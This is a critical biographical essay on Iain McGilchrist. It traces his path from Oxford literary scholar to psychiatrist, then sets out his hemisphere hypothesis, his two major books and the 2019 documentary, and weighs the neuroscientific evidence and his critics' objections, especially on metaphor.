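# Iain McGilchrist: from Oxford literary scholar to psychiatrist and critic of machine thinking

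## How did an Oxford literary scholar become a psychiatrist?

Iain McGilchrist (born 1953) is a British psychiatrist and writer who taught English literature at Oxford before he trained as a doctor. He is best known for two long books, *The Master and His Emissary* (2009) and *The Matter with Things* (2021), which argue that the two halves of the brain attend to the world in different ways and that the modern West relies too much on one of them. People concerned with artificial intelligence quote him because he sees it as that one-sided attention built into machines.

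### Literature at Oxford

McGilchrist won scholarships to Winchester College and then to New College, Oxford. In *The Matter with Things*, an interview named after his book (Gault and Clark, 2023), he said that he had wanted to read philosophy and theology. But candidates had to sit the entrance examination in a school subject, and he was studying English at the time. His interviewers were the critic John Bayley and Christopher Tolkien, who taught him Anglo-Saxon. They told him that philosophy and theology was not an honours degree and that he should come and do English. According to the Von Hügel Institute, a Catholic research institute in Cambridge, he won two prizes in 1974, the Charles Oldham for work on Shakespeare and the Chancellor's for an English essay. In 1975 he took a "congratulated" first, meaning that the examiners formally praised his papers.

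Also in 1975, All Souls College elected him to a Prize Fellowship. All Souls has no undergraduates, and its Prize Fellowships give a very small number of young Oxford graduates seven years of paid freedom, with "no questions asked", as McGilchrist puts it. He did some teaching and otherwise read what he liked. He had meant to write a doctorate on eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century literature. But the philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that he could take a broader view and talked him out of it, according to an interview that Darwin College, Cambridge, published before McGilchrist lectured there in 2024. So he learned Russian, went to lectures and seminars in philosophy, and studied psychology.

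That first fellowship ran from 1975 to 1982. The college elected him again for 1984 to 1991, which covered much of his medical training, and a third time for 2002 to 2004. It is hard to imagine his later career without these fellowships, since a junior lecturer who needed publications in one field would have had little freedom to explore several.

McGilchrist's main work from his first fellowship was *Against Criticism*, which Faber published in 1982. He starts from the claim that a poem exists only in its exact words and their order, so nobody could have imagined it if the poet hadn't written it. He also thinks poems involve the body. In The Morning News' *Iain McGilchrist*, an interview about his 2009 book, he spoke of a poem's movement as "aligned with our pulse and breath", and he told Bright, in *On The Master and his Emissary*, that a work of art can change a person's heart rate or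 bring tears to the eyes. He compares explaining a poem by paraphrase, as happens in seminars, to explaining a joke. The paraphrase consists of general ideas that a reader could have found in another poem or in none, and it loses whatever made this one worth reading.

The American critic Cleanth Brooks had made part of this argument in 1947, when he attacked "the heresy of paraphrase." McGilchrist put more emphasis on the body, and he came to suspect that the trouble with criticism was a special case of the mind-body problem, the question of how mental life relates to the physical body. An obvious objection is that good critics do not offer the paraphrase as a substitute for the poem. A reader who needs help with an obsolete word or a buried allusion often goes back to the lines and hears more in them, so making things explicit does not always ruin a poem.

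The book had little impact at the time, and McGilchrist believes Faber remaindered it after about 400 sales. The summary above comes from interviews he gave after 2009, when he had worked on the brain for some two decades. In them he describes the book with the same words ("embodied", "implicit", "decontextualized") that he uses for the difference between the hemispheres. He may therefore remember the book as closer to his later theory than it would have seemed in 1982.

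### Medicine

By the time he wrote *Against Criticism*, McGilchrist had already decided to leave. Thinking about poems had led him to the mind-body problem and then to philosophy seminars, where he found the approach "too disembodied", a complaint he has often repeated in interviews. He told The Morning News that understanding would come from living among people "whose lives were altered when something in their brains affected their minds", or the other way round. His model was the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose *Awakenings* (1973) describes patients whom a drug roused after decades of near-immobility. Sacks wrote about an illness as a change in the world as one particular person experiences it, and McGilchrist wanted to do similar work on the border between neurology and psychiatry.

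A philosopher could fairly object that treating patients does not settle the mind-body question. Materialists and dualists both accept that a stroke can change someone's character, but they disagree about what follows from that. McGilchrist's complaint was perhaps more that the philosophers started too far from any actual case.

He went to medical school in Southampton and by about 1989 was at the Maudsley Hospital in south London, one of Britain's leading psychiatric teaching hospitals. There he trained on the Neuropsychiatry and Epilepsy Unit, the Children's Unit and the Forensic Unit and then, as a senior registrar (the last grade before consultant), on the national referral units for psychosis and for eating disorders. He became a consultant psychiatrist at the Bethlem Royal and Maudsley NHS Trust and clinical director of acute mental health services for its southern sector. He also ran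 a community mental health team in a poor and ethnically mixed part of south London. The work was general psychiatry and included depression, anxiety, addiction and personality disorders, as well as the psychoses he was interested in as a researcher.

McGilchrist told Bright that literature had taught him to enter other people's mental worlds, which is a large part of a psychiatrist's job. He also said that philosophy had made him sceptical of colleagues who thought it obvious that a human being is a machine.

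### The right hemisphere

The upper part of the brain has two halves, the left and right hemispheres, connected by a thick band of fibres called the corpus callosum. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite side of the body. Lateralisation is the degree to which a mental ability depends more on one hemisphere than on the other. Speech, the standard example, depends on the left hemisphere in almost all right-handed people. During his neurological training, McGilchrist heard almost nothing about the right hemisphere. He told Gault and Clark that it seemed to be "there just to prop up the left and stop it falling over".

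Around 1990, about a year after he arrived at the Maudsley, McGilchrist saw a notice for a lecture by John Cutting, a psychiatrist he had never heard of. Cutting had just published *The Right Cerebral Hemisphere and Psychiatric Disorders*, and the lecture had the same title. Some of the evidence about the hemispheres comes from lesion studies, in which researchers infer what a part of the brain does from what people lose when a stroke, tumour or injury damages it. Cutting had done this kind of work in 1989, when he compared the distorted body image of people with damage to one hemisphere with that of people with schizophrenia, a severe mental illness whose symptoms can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised speech.

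McGilchrist describes the hour as a eureka moment. Cutting said that the right hemisphere recognises a thing as an individual, while the left treats it as a member of a category. The right also pays more attention to context and is more closely connected to the body. It understands implied meaning, as in metaphor, irony and jokes, but cannot speak. Each of these points matched one in McGilchrist's book about poems. The poem as something unique, bodily and necessarily implicit seemed to belong to the right hemisphere, and the paraphrase to the left. This also gave him an explanation for his struggle to write the book, since he had been trying to put into analytic language what the speaking half of the brain handles badly.

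In the lecture, McGilchrist found a correspondence between a theory of poetry and a set of neurological findings. It is attractive, but it does not show that critics paraphrase because of their left hemispheres. A person could accept everything Cutting said about brain damage and still think *Against Criticism* wrong about poems. McGilchrist took the correspondence as a lead. He mentioned his book to Cutting afterwards, Cutting asked to read it, and an invitation to join Cutting's research followed.

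### His own research

McGilchrist and Cutting (1995) published their main joint study, *Somatic Delusions in Schizophrenia and the Affective Psychoses*, in the British Journal of Psychiatry. It was the first systematic study of the false beliefs that psychotic patients hold about their own bodies. They sorted by content the delusions that came up in interviews with 550 patients, and found that the diagnostic groups differed in the kinds of delusion and the body parts involved. Among the men, those with schizophrenia placed the trouble mainly on the left side of the body, and those with depression mainly on the right.

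Because each hemisphere of the brain serves the opposite side of the body, delusions about the left side may reflect a disturbance in the right hemisphere. McGilchrist and Cutting claimed only "some support" for this link, and they were right to be modest. They reported the difference between sides for male patients only, and it rests on what patients said, which is indirect evidence about the brain.

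McGilchrist held a research fellowship in neuroimaging at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore. Neuroimaging means scanning the living brain, either to measure its structure or to see which areas are active during a task. A team at the hospital was measuring the planum temporale, a patch of cortex on the upper surface of the temporal lobe that helps to process language. In most people the left planum temporale is larger than the right, and *Leftward asymmetry of the planum temporale and its association with language* (2025) ranks this difference among the most pronounced structural asymmetries of the cortex.

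Richard Petty and his Johns Hopkins colleagues reported the first result in *Reversal of asymmetry of the planum temporale in schizophrenia* (1995). They took magnetic resonance scans of 14 right-handed patients and 14 healthy people, each matched to a patient by age, sex, handedness, race and parents' social position. The right planum temporale had a larger surface than the left in 13 of the patients but only two of the healthy people. Heschl's gyrus, a neighbouring area that receives sound, was symmetrical in both groups, which suggests that the reversal was specific to the language area. The degree of asymmetry also correlated with the severity of the patients' thought disorder, the disorganised thinking that shows in their speech.

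Barta, Pearlson and colleagues (1997) followed up the earlier finding in *Planum temporale asymmetry reversal in schizophrenia*. McGilchrist is fifth of the paper's eleven authors, who refer to the earlier finding as their own. They found the reversal again in a comparison of 28 patients and 32 healthy people, but this was not an independent check because the new sample included the original subjects. Oddly, they also found that the patients' right planum temporale was larger than normal in area, but its grey matter was only half as thick as in the healthy group.

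Other groups have since got mixed results, and some saw no reversal at all. Borawski, Papadatou-Pastou and colleagues (2026), in *Structural asymmetries in the planum temporale in patients with schizophrenia*, pooled 28 results from 1,409 people and found an atypical asymmetry in the patients and a smaller planum temporale on the left. So there seems to be an average difference, but it is probably much weaker than 13 out of 14 would suggest.

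The best reason for thinking so comes from *Large-scale analysis of structural brain asymmetries in schizophrenia via the ENIGMA consortium* (2023), in which Schijven, Postema and colleagues compared 5,080 people with schizophrenia with 6,015 controls. They found reliable differences in asymmetry in only two regions. In each, the group averages differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to tell a patient's scan from anyone else's. They did not measure the planum temporale separately, so this is not a direct retest. But they warn that small samples tend to exaggerate effects, and 14 patients is a very small sample.

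### From Sass to synthesis

McGilchrist was well into this work when Cutting wrote to him, excitedly, about a new book. In *Madness and Modernism* (1992), the American psychologist Louis Sass compared the experiences described by people with schizophrenia to the art and thought of the previous hundred years. McGilchrist counted some 25 parallels, perhaps more. He already believed that in schizophrenia the right hemisphere stops working properly and the left compensates, "in overdrive", and he now proposed that a whole culture could drift the same way without anyone being ill. By his own account, this led him to write *The Master and His Emissary*.

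His research gave this step less support than the story suggests. The scans measured the size and thickness of brain tissue, which do not show which hemisphere is dominant. If anything, the later and larger studies point to the left hemisphere. Borawski and colleagues found the loss of size there, and Schijven and colleagues traced both of their small differences mainly to thinner cortex on that side. A smaller region need not be a weaker one, so this does not refute him, but a reader of his account would not expect it. Sass's parallels are likenesses between descriptions, and similar descriptions can have quite different causes behind them.

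McGilchrist has published little original research compared with his work synthesising other people's. It consists mainly of one clinical paper as first author, which 31 later publications had cited by April 2024, and a contribution to a large team's imaging work. The Royal College of Psychiatrists, in its profile *Dr Iain McGilchrist*, calls him a "neuroscience researcher" among other things, which is accurate but could suggest that original research is a larger part of his work than it is. The manuscript of *The Matter with Things* ran to about 591,000 words with its bibliography, and nearly all the experiments and case reports in it are other people's. When he told Darwin College that he had gone on researching hemisphere difference for 30 years, he was talking mostly about clinical practice and very extensive reading. Specialists seldom read so widely, but the reliability of his claims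 about the brain depends on the quality of the studies he cites and how well he interprets them.

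## What do his books and the documentary argue?

McGilchrist's two main books rest on the hemisphere hypothesis, which holds that both hemispheres of the brain take part in everything people do, but each attends to the world in its own way. In *The Master and His Emissary* he uses it to explain Western history, and in *The Matter with Things* to argue about what is real.

### From what to how

The popular picture of the two hemispheres grew out of operations in the 1960s. Surgeons in California cut the corpus callosum of people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading between the two halves of the brain, and researchers could then test each half separately. In *The Divided Brain*, a 2019 documentary about McGilchrist, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes an experiment from that time. A patient stares at a dot on a screen while a picture of an apple flashes to one side.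 If it appears on the right, it reaches the left hemisphere, which can speak, and the patient names the apple. If it appears on the left, it reaches the right hemisphere, and the patient reports seeing nothing.

McGilchrist agrees with his critics that popular writers were wrong to conclude from such results that the left hemisphere handles language and reason while the right handles pictures, emotion and creativity. By the 1990s researchers had found that both hemispheres contribute to all of these, and most dropped the subject. In an introduction to *The Master and his Emissary* that he put on his website in 2022, he recalls seeing the headline "Psychiatrist debunks the left brain/right brain myth" and finding that the article was about him.

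But he thinks the scientists gave up too early. In *Iain McGilchrist on 'The Master and His Emissary'*, a radio interview for To the Best of Our Knowledge, he pointed out that the hemispheres differ in weight, shape, cell structure and balance of neurotransmitters, and that a stroke has quite different effects depending on the side. In *Boyle Lecture 2026*, McGilchrist (2026) argues that people who thought of the brain as a machine asked the wrong question. They asked what each hemisphere does, and found that each does everything. He asks instead how each hemisphere attends to the world, and for what purpose.

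McGilchrist's standard example is a bird feeding on gravel. It needs narrow, precise attention to pick out a seed it already knows it wants. A bird with only that kind of attention would soon be eaten, so it also needs a broad, open watchfulness for whatever may turn up. He believes these two kinds of attention are so hard to combine in a single mass of neurons that evolution gave every creature with a brain two such masses.

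The documentary includes an experiment on this point by Onur Güntürkün, who studies the brains of birds. A pigeon's optic nerves cross completely, so when he caps one eye, the bird sees with only the hemisphere opposite the uncovered eye. He trained pigeons to peck at holiday photographs with people in them, then cut up the people in the photographs and scattered the pieces across the picture. Pigeons using the left hemisphere kept pecking, since they could still see a head or an arm. Pigeons using the right hemisphere no longer recognised a human, because the parts were in the wrong places. Both hemispheres could do the original task, but they used different strategies.

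That is good evidence for the "how, not what" part of the hypothesis, at least in pigeons. McGilchrist goes much further, making the philosophical claim that attention helps determine what a person finds. Someone who attends narrowly finds separate objects to use, while someone who attends broadly finds connections. He concludes that the two kinds of attention bring two "worlds" into being.

McGilchrist describes the left hemisphere's world as familiar, fixed, general and lifeless. He compares it to a map, which is useful because it leaves almost everything out. The right hemisphere's world is more like the land. Nothing there quite repeats itself, everything is in motion, and much of what matters is implicit. When a guest says "It's hot in here", for example, the words only describe the temperature, but a host who takes in the situation understands them as a request to open a window. McGilchrist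 objects only to mistaking the map for the land, which he thinks the modern West does all the time.

McGilchrist also explains how the two hemispheres should cooperate, though readers can easily miss this because he criticizes the left so harshly. He thinks most experience should go from the right hemisphere to the left and back again. A musician, for example, is first drawn to a piece as a whole, then takes the hard passages apart and works on the fingering, and finally has to forget all that to perform. He considers the analysis in the middle valuable, as long as people don't stop there.

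Admirers sometimes apply the hemisphere hypothesis too freely. Reiss (2026), in *The Implications for Education of the Human Mind's Understanding of Reality*, recalls a psychology experiment in which people watch a video of a basketball game and count the passes. He counted correctly but missed a student in a gorilla costume who walked on and waved. "That's the left hemisphere in charge!" he writes of scientists who refused to believe they had missed it too. The experiment shows that people concentrating on one task can miss something obvious, but it did not measure activity in either hemisphere.

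### *The Master and His Emissary*

Yale University Press published the first of the two books in 2009. It has 608 pages and, according to Resurgence's film review *The Divided Brain*, took McGilchrist 20 years to write. Resurgence put its sales at over 100,000 about ten years after publication. Reiss repeats a report of over 200,000 without giving a source.

McGilchrist attributes the fable in the title to Nietzsche, though he has admitted on the interview series BatGap that he cannot find it in Nietzsche's work. *The Two Brains*, an earlier review in Resurgence, summarises it as the story of a wise spiritual master who is devoted to his people. As his domain grows, he has to rely on emissaries to administer the distant regions. The most able of them loses respect for him and works to usurp him.

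The master is the right hemisphere and the emissary the left, which surprises people who have heard that the left is dominant. McGilchrist concedes that the story treats hemispheres as people, and he attributes the delegation to natural selection. To explain why the emissary wins, he jokes that the left hemisphere is "the Berlusconi of the brain", after the Italian prime minister who owned television channels, because it controls speech. Anyone who wants to defend the right hemisphere's view of things therefore has to rely on the left hemisphere to put it into words, a difficulty he also had in writing *Against Criticism*.

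McGilchrist devotes the first half of the book to the brain and the second to Western history. He finds three periods in which a civilisation flourished with the two kinds of attention in balance: Athens from the sixth century BC, Rome at the start of the empire, and Europe in the early Renaissance. Each time, he argues, the balance then shifted steadily towards the left hemisphere. Greece and Rome collapsed, and he fears that the modern West will follow them. In his account, the balance has also sometimes shifted back. He regards Romanticism, for example, as a partial recovery from the Enlightenment, and Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022) describes his history as an oscillation.

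Much of his evidence comes from art. The documentary contrasts early Roman portraits, which show individuals with character, with later ones, which face forward without emotion and express status. McGilchrist also compares a fourteenth-century crucifixion, which has no depth or landscape, with an *Adoration of the Kings* from 1500, which has perspective and a ruined building that places the scene in the past. He associates depth, in space and in time, with the right hemisphere. This seems a little convenient, because Renaissance perspective was also a geometrical method with explicit rules, and someone with the opposite theory could easily have claimed it for the left hemisphere.

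He thinks the present case is worse than the earlier ones because people have rebuilt their surroundings to match the map. Since the Industrial Revolution, they have lived more and more among straight lines, identical products and bureaucratic procedures, so a person who looks up from the map sees something much like it. In the film he adds surveillance cameras to the list, arguing that a society that wants control and has lost trust needs to monitor everyone.

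McGilchrist's claim makes most sense as one about habits of attention. It does not require the left hemisphere to have grown since the Renaissance, and he told To the Best of Our Knowledge that both hemispheres are active all the time. But the world people experience can be more like one hemisphere's version or the other's, depending partly on what they think they are doing. When he says that Westerners "behave like people who have right hemisphere damage", he is making a comparison. Jonathan Rowson, a supporter who appears in the film, calls "hemisphere" a shorthand for a way of seeing the world.

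This makes the theory more plausible, since nobody has to explain how brains could change so much in a few centuries. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't scan ancient brains and have to rely on evidence from statues, books and institutions. And if "left hemisphere" is shorthand for abstract, controlling thought, a historian could tell much the same story without mentioning the brain.

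### *The Matter with Things*

McGilchrist's answer to this is the main argument of his second large book, which Perspectiva published in two volumes in November 2021. Reiss says it is 1,578 pages long and has reportedly sold over 100,000 copies. Readers with less time can turn to two short books, *The Divided Brain and the Search for Meaning* (2012) and *Ways of Attending* (2018).

McGilchrist argues that the two hemispheres' pictures of the world contradict each other, so philosophers who want to be consistent have to rely on one of them. For more than 2,000 years they have had little except temperament to guide the choice. But if brain science shows that one hemisphere is the better judge of reality, and we can recognise which hemisphere's picture a philosophy resembles, we have a reason to prefer some philosophies to others.

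The first part of the book deals with the means to truth: attention, perception, judgement, emotional and social intelligence, cognitive intelligence and creativity. McGilchrist argues that the right hemisphere is generally better at these, except for what he calls apprehension, the ability to get hold of things and use them. He contrasts this with comprehension, which is seeing how things fit together. His most striking evidence concerns delusions. He examines about 25 bizarre syndromes and says that all but one occur always or much more often after damage to the right hemisphere. In the film, the neurologist Jürg Kesselring describes a similar case, in which a travel writer woke in the night, failed to recognise his own arm and threw it out of bed, landing on the floor with it.

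In the second part, McGilchrist discusses the four paths to truth: science, reason, intuition and imagination. He thinks that each has limits, that people need all four, and that the right hemisphere contributes more than the left to each. He objects to treating science and reason as the only paths, but he is not attacking science itself, which supplies most of the evidence in the first part.

In the third part, McGilchrist asks what is then found to be real, covering opposites, time, motion, space, matter, consciousness, value, purpose and the sacred. He attacks scientific materialism, the view that reality consists of matter without mind or purpose and that everything else follows from its workings. He thinks materialists mistake the left hemisphere's picture of the world, made up of separate, lifeless parts, for the world itself. He believes relations come first and make things what they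 are. For example, a single note means nothing alone, but notes in relation to each other make music. He also holds that people discover values such as goodness and beauty rather than invent them.

He sides with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead on consciousness. In the Boyle Lecture he takes the "panexperientialist view that consciousness pervades all that is in the cosmos", with spirit and body as different aspects of the same being. If this view is right, consciousness did not first appear when matter became complicated enough, and there is no need to explain how dead matter could produce experience. But anyone who holds the view must instead explain how whatever experience there is in an atom or a stone adds up to a mind like ours.

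I would put the weak point between the first part and the third.

The evidence about delusions suggests that people with right-hemisphere damage are bad at judging whether an arm is their own. A doctor can check that judgment, but nobody can check a theory of the cosmos in the same way, so the evidence tells us little about who is reliable in metaphysics. McGilchrist also classifies materialism by its resemblance to a kind of attention, without testing materialists. He claims only that one view is more likely to be true "other things being equal", but in philosophy they seldom are, and the usual arguments for materialism still need answers. He offers some answers from physics and philosophy, which readers can judge without relying on the hemisphere hypothesis.

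### The documentary

Manfred Becker directed and Vanessa Dylyn produced *The Divided Brain*, a 78-minute Canadian film. Bullfrog Films, its American distributor, credits Dylyn and Stephen Milton as writers and Seana McKenna as narrator. The film had its Canadian premiere in Toronto on 9 April 2019, and Voigt (2019), in *Food For Thought*, reported that the Documentary channel would show it that summer. McIntyre Media offers a 53-minute version to Canadian schools and colleges. Bullfrog released the film in the United States in 2021.

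The film follows McGilchrist as he visits scientists, patients and admirers. The strongest scenes are those with patients. One woman, asked to spread tomato sauce over a whole pizza, covers only part of it and is surprised to find a bare patch when someone turns it round. She has neglect, a condition in which a person loses awareness of one side of the world, often after a stroke in the right hemisphere. The film then presents modern society as having a kind of neglect too. Former Archbishop of Canterbury Rowan Williams talks about economic growth, and others discuss the financial crisis and schools. The comedian John Cleese says he heard of the book from Terry Gilliam at a Monty Python lunch.

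McGilchrist is sometimes more careful than the film. When the neuroanatomist Jill Bolte Taylor tells him about the bliss she felt after a stroke in her left hemisphere, he says it would be too simple to call this the activity of the right hemisphere. But the narrator says that "the problem is inside our modern brain." Near the end, researchers show that people from different cultures see an optical illusion differently, and that some group a monkey with a banana while others group it with a panda. These are real findings about culture, but nobody in those scenes compares hemispheres.

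The documentary includes critics. Gazzaniga says that McGilchrist has built a story on a selected set of findings, and that he himself doesn't have the freedom to "go off on a larger metaphor". Güntürkün calls the book "a fantastic book that I don't believe in". He says scientists may go one step beyond what they know, but "two steps are punished". He thinks that in 30 years the book will be either the bible of neuroscientists or forgotten. But the main passage of criticism lasts about a minute and a half, and then the narrator describes McGilchrist as "stepping away from this debate" to look for other evidence. That is a pity, because Güntürkün's pigeons are some of the best evidence in the film, and he plainly doesn't think they support the rest of its argument.

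Most of the praise on the distributor's page consists of short endorsements. The fullest independent review is POV Magazine's *Different Brainwaves*, in which Pat Mullen welcomes the film's dissenting voices and prefers its conversations to its exposition. He writes of McGilchrist, "Although he muddles it, he's on to something." Sauve (2021) is more critical in a personal blog post, *The Divided Brain (2019)*. He accepts the distinction between detail and whole but thinks it is too great a leap to apply it to society, and that the interviewees end up blaming one cause for everything they dislike. Flores Kauffman reports in *The Divided Brain* that, at the premiere, McGilchrist joined a discussion by Skype with the psychiatrist Norman Doidge and the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who did not entirely agree with him.

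### Skye and Ralston College

McGilchrist now lives and writes on the Isle of Skye, off the west coast of Scotland, and travels to lecture. He runs a website, Channel McGilchrist, for his talks and writing. His readers come from many fields outside brain science. He says in the film that economists are among the people who write to him most often. He also gave the Boyle Lecture on God and the nature of truth, and Reiss replied to it by discussing the teaching of science and religion.

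On 30 September 2025, Ralston College (2025) announced that McGilchrist would succeed Peterson as its Chancellor. Ralston is a small humanities college in Savannah, Georgia, which admitted its first master's students in 2022. McGilchrist had given its Sophia Lectures in 2024, on wholeness, imagination and the cosmos. Under Peterson the role included giving lectures and seminars and conferring degrees, and Peterson remains connected with the college as a Visitor. In accepting, McGilchrist said that the future of Western universities "lies in the balance" and praised Ralston's commitment to free thought and the humanities. He had complained in the film that education is too often a matter of "ingesting information", and as Chancellor he can encourage a different approach at Ralston.

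## Does brain science support him?

McGilchrist's best evidence is his survey of some 25 delusional syndromes, all but one of which occur mainly after damage to the right hemisphere. Denial of paralysis (anosognosia) illustrates this pattern. Suppose a stroke in the right hemisphere has paralysed a woman's left arm. When asked to raise both arms, she raises only the right, but says that she has raised both or that the left one is a little tired today. In *A response to commentators* (2019), McGilchrist describes such patients as making "fatuously optimistic predictions." He says patients with damage to the left hemisphere are more realistic about their handicaps and tend towards pessimism.

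A paralysed arm is much the same disability on either side, so the paralysis alone can't explain the difference in attitude. In McGilchrist's account, the left hemisphere deals with what is already known and favours consistency over experience. Without the right hemisphere to correct it, the left continues as if the arm works.

The pattern he reports has other possible explanations. One is that strokes in the left hemisphere often damage speech, and a patient who can't speak can't tell the doctor that her arm is fine, so any count that relies on interviews will miss some delusions after left-sided damage. Another is that a few regions on the right keep track of the limbs. A stroke there could produce the denial even if the rest of the hemisphere were no better than the left at judging what is real. These points probably don't account for a pattern this lopsided. But for it to be evidence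 about the whole hemisphere, he would need to show that the syndromes come from damage scattered across the right side and not from damage to a few shared regions.

The evidence about attention is more direct. Researchers show people a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's. People with damage to the right side of the brain tend to have trouble with the large letter, and people with damage to the left side tend to have trouble with the small ones. McGilchrist calls this probably the best attested of all hemisphere differences, and he cites about two dozen works in support, including reviews from 2016 and 2017.

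He also has good evidence from animals. Fish are more likely to bite at targets they see on their right, and cuttlefish attack prey on the right while they scan for predators on the left. Prospect reports his example of a nematode worm that is asymmetrical even though it has only 302 neurons. Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for his work with split-brain patients, wrote that each disconnected hemisphere seemed to have "a separate mind of its own."

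### The critics

Hardly any of McGilchrist's scientific critics deny that the hemispheres differ. In *Left Brain, Right Brain*, an essay for PLoS Biology, Corballis (2014) describes asymmetries in mice, frogs, chimpanzees and human fetuses. He discusses *The Master and His Emissary* in only two sentences, concluding that it "goes far beyond the neurological facts." He gives little argument for this conclusion, so people who cite the essay as a refutation overstate what it shows.

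Corballis reports one finding that is a serious problem for McGilchrist's claim that every important difference between the hemispheres comes from the kind of attention each pays. Researchers scanned people at rest and measured how lopsided the activity was in different brain regions. If one underlying difference produced all the others, people with a strong asymmetry in one region should tend to have strong asymmetries elsewhere. Instead, they found four uncorrelated dimensions of asymmetry, with vision and attention leaning to the right and language and internal thought to the left.

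McGilchrist could answer that evolution divided the brain for one reason but through several mechanisms. That may be true, but then the two kinds of attention would explain where the asymmetries came from, and a person's score on one asymmetry still wouldn't predict their scores on the others.

In 2019 the journal Religion, Brain and Behavior invited specialists to comment on McGilchrist's article *Cerebral lateralization and religion* (2019). Two of the commentaries came from neuroscientists. Prantik Kundu and Derek Smith thought he was "too biased to finding whole hemisphere differences", and that the evidence did not support a stark opposition between two forms of attention. Michael Spezio, who teaches psychology and neuroscience at Scripps College, called the theory at worst "a set of easily falsified claims."

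McGilchrist replied that they had answered a different question. Most neuroscientists start with a function and ask where in the brain it happens, and they usually find it partly in each hemisphere. He starts with a hemisphere and asks what is distinctive about it. He points out that a new Ferrari and an old banger perform the same functions, but a buyer still wants to know how they differ.

McGilchrist clearly had a stronger case than Spezio on one point, the distinction between whole and detail. Spezio had cited only one study against it, which tested hearing in 24 women. The researchers wrote that in vision the left hemisphere favours detail and the right favours the whole, and that studies using their method seldom detect this difference.

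McGilchrist was less careful in citing Onur Güntürkün, whose pigeons appear in the documentary. He wrote that Güntürkün had publicly supported him, and quoted a 2013 newspaper interview in which Güntürkün said that McGilchrist was right "at a deep level". In the film, however, Güntürkün says that he doesn't believe in the book. He may accept that the hemispheres contribute different sides of a personality but reject the conclusions McGilchrist draws from this. McGilchrist's reply gives no indication that Güntürkün has any doubts.

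Spezio returned to the subject in May 2026, after the Boyle Lecture, in *The Boyle Lectures and the Brain*. He wrote it for the International Society for Science and Religion, which helps to run the lectures. He argues that McGilchrist's view of the brain borders on pseudoscience and sometimes crosses into it. He compares it to the "triune brain", Paul MacLean's idea that the human brain consists of a reptile's brain with two newer layers on top. Theologians and therapists kept using that model for decades after specialists in brain evolution had shown it to be wrong. Spezio says that neither lesion studies nor scans support McGilchrist's central claims. Most of the recent evidence Spezio cites concerns metaphor.

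### Metaphor as a test

Metaphor is a good test because McGilchrist makes a definite claim about it. In the Boyle Lecture, he says that the right hemisphere "understands metaphor, where the left hemisphere takes things literally."

The claim goes back to the 1970s, when researchers asked patients with brain damage to match pictures to sentences, including one about "colorful music". Those with right-sided damage chose the literal picture more often than those with left-sided damage. The lesion evidence on metaphor is extensive but not very consistent, although McGilchrist calls it "extensive, consistent and compelling" in his 2019 reply. The patients who chose the wrong pictures in the first study could explain the same metaphors correctly in words, so the pictures may have been the problem. *Flying under the radar*, a 2014 paper on figurative language after brain damage, points out that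 some later studies tested no patients with left-sided damage and that some used as few as three items.

Cardillo, McQuire and Chatterjee (2018) tried to improve on earlier studies in *Selective Metaphor Impairments After Left, Not Right, Hemisphere Injury*. They tested 20 patients with left-sided damage, 20 with right-sided damage and 20 healthy people on 60 metaphors, each paired with a literal sentence that used the same key word. For "The coffee was a caffeine bullet", people chose from "energy jolt", "military ammunition", "soothing lullaby" and "funny teacher". The patients with right-sided damage got about 88 percent of the metaphors right, compared with 90 percent for the healthy people. Those with left-sided damage got about 80 percent, but the difference between the two patient groups was not statistically significant.

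Cardillo and her colleagues then looked for individuals who had trouble with metaphors but not with literal sentences. They found four, all with damage on the left. When these four got a metaphor wrong, they mostly chose the literal answer, in one case 93 percent of the time. This is awkward for McGilchrist, because they had an intact right hemisphere, the one that is supposed to understand metaphor. (Healthy people's mistakes were mostly literal too, so literalism may just be what happens when anyone misses a metaphor.)

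Spezio reports this result accurately but omits facts that weaken it. There were only four such patients. If four of the 40 patients were picked at random, all four would come from the left-damaged group about one time in 19, and all four would have damage on the same side, left or right, about one time in nine. The groups also did not differ significantly. Most importantly, the metaphors were moderately familiar, and Cardillo and colleagues say that truly novel ones still need testing.

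McGilchrist had already centred his defence on novelty. He thinks a worn-out metaphor hardly works as a metaphor any more, so the left hemisphere can handle it like any stock phrase. He cites an experiment in which "babies are angels" favoured the left hemisphere and "rainclouds are pregnant ghosts" favoured the right.

The scanning evidence is mixed. In *Neural network of metaphor comprehension*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023) pooled 30 studies with 480 participants and found five regions that were consistently active when people understood metaphors, all in the left hemisphere. Spezio cites this too, and his summary is again correct but incomplete. Huang and her colleagues also found consistent right-hemisphere activity in studies of novel metaphors, as McGilchrist's distinction predicts. They attribute this to difficulty, and Cardillo and colleagues similarly suggest that the right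 hemisphere helps when a sentence is demanding. McGilchrist denies that difficulty or novelty can explain the right hemisphere's involvement.

He also has a reasonable objection to the method. This kind of analysis looks for places where peaks of activity coincide across studies. If metaphors activate the right hemisphere broadly but in a different spot in each study, the peaks won't coincide and the analysis will find little there. An earlier team suggested that this explained its own weak results in the right hemisphere.

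Some further support comes from an experiment McGilchrist cites, which stimulated people's brains through the skull. Interfering with the back of the right temporal lobe, but not the left, affected their understanding of novel metaphors. Several of Cardillo's patients had damage in that area but showed no special difficulty with the metaphors she used, which were more familiar.

The right hemisphere probably contributes to understanding fresh or difficult metaphors, for reasons still in dispute, and the left does much of the processing of ordinary ones. McGilchrist said something close to this in 2019. The sentence in his 2026 lecture omits the qualifications, and without them it is false. Spezio is right to object to such claims, though neither Cardillo's study nor Huang's shows that the underlying theory is worthless.

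### What would count against the theory?

The psychologist and theologian Fraser Watts defended McGilchrist in a reply to Spezio. He accepts Spezio's summary of the scans but doubts that the scans are relevant. Scanners measure blood flow while people do a task, he writes, and McGilchrist's theory is about how each hemisphere approaches a task, not what it can do. He thinks the lesion evidence generally favours McGilchrist, but that the study of metaphor may call for refining the theory.

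This is partly fair, since two hemispheres that are both active during a task may still be doing different things. But researchers can measure a hemisphere's approach, as they did in the experiments with large and small letters and in Güntürkün's work with pigeons. McGilchrist himself cites scans that show right-sided activity when people process metaphors, so neither he nor Watts can dismiss scans as beside the point when they don't support him.

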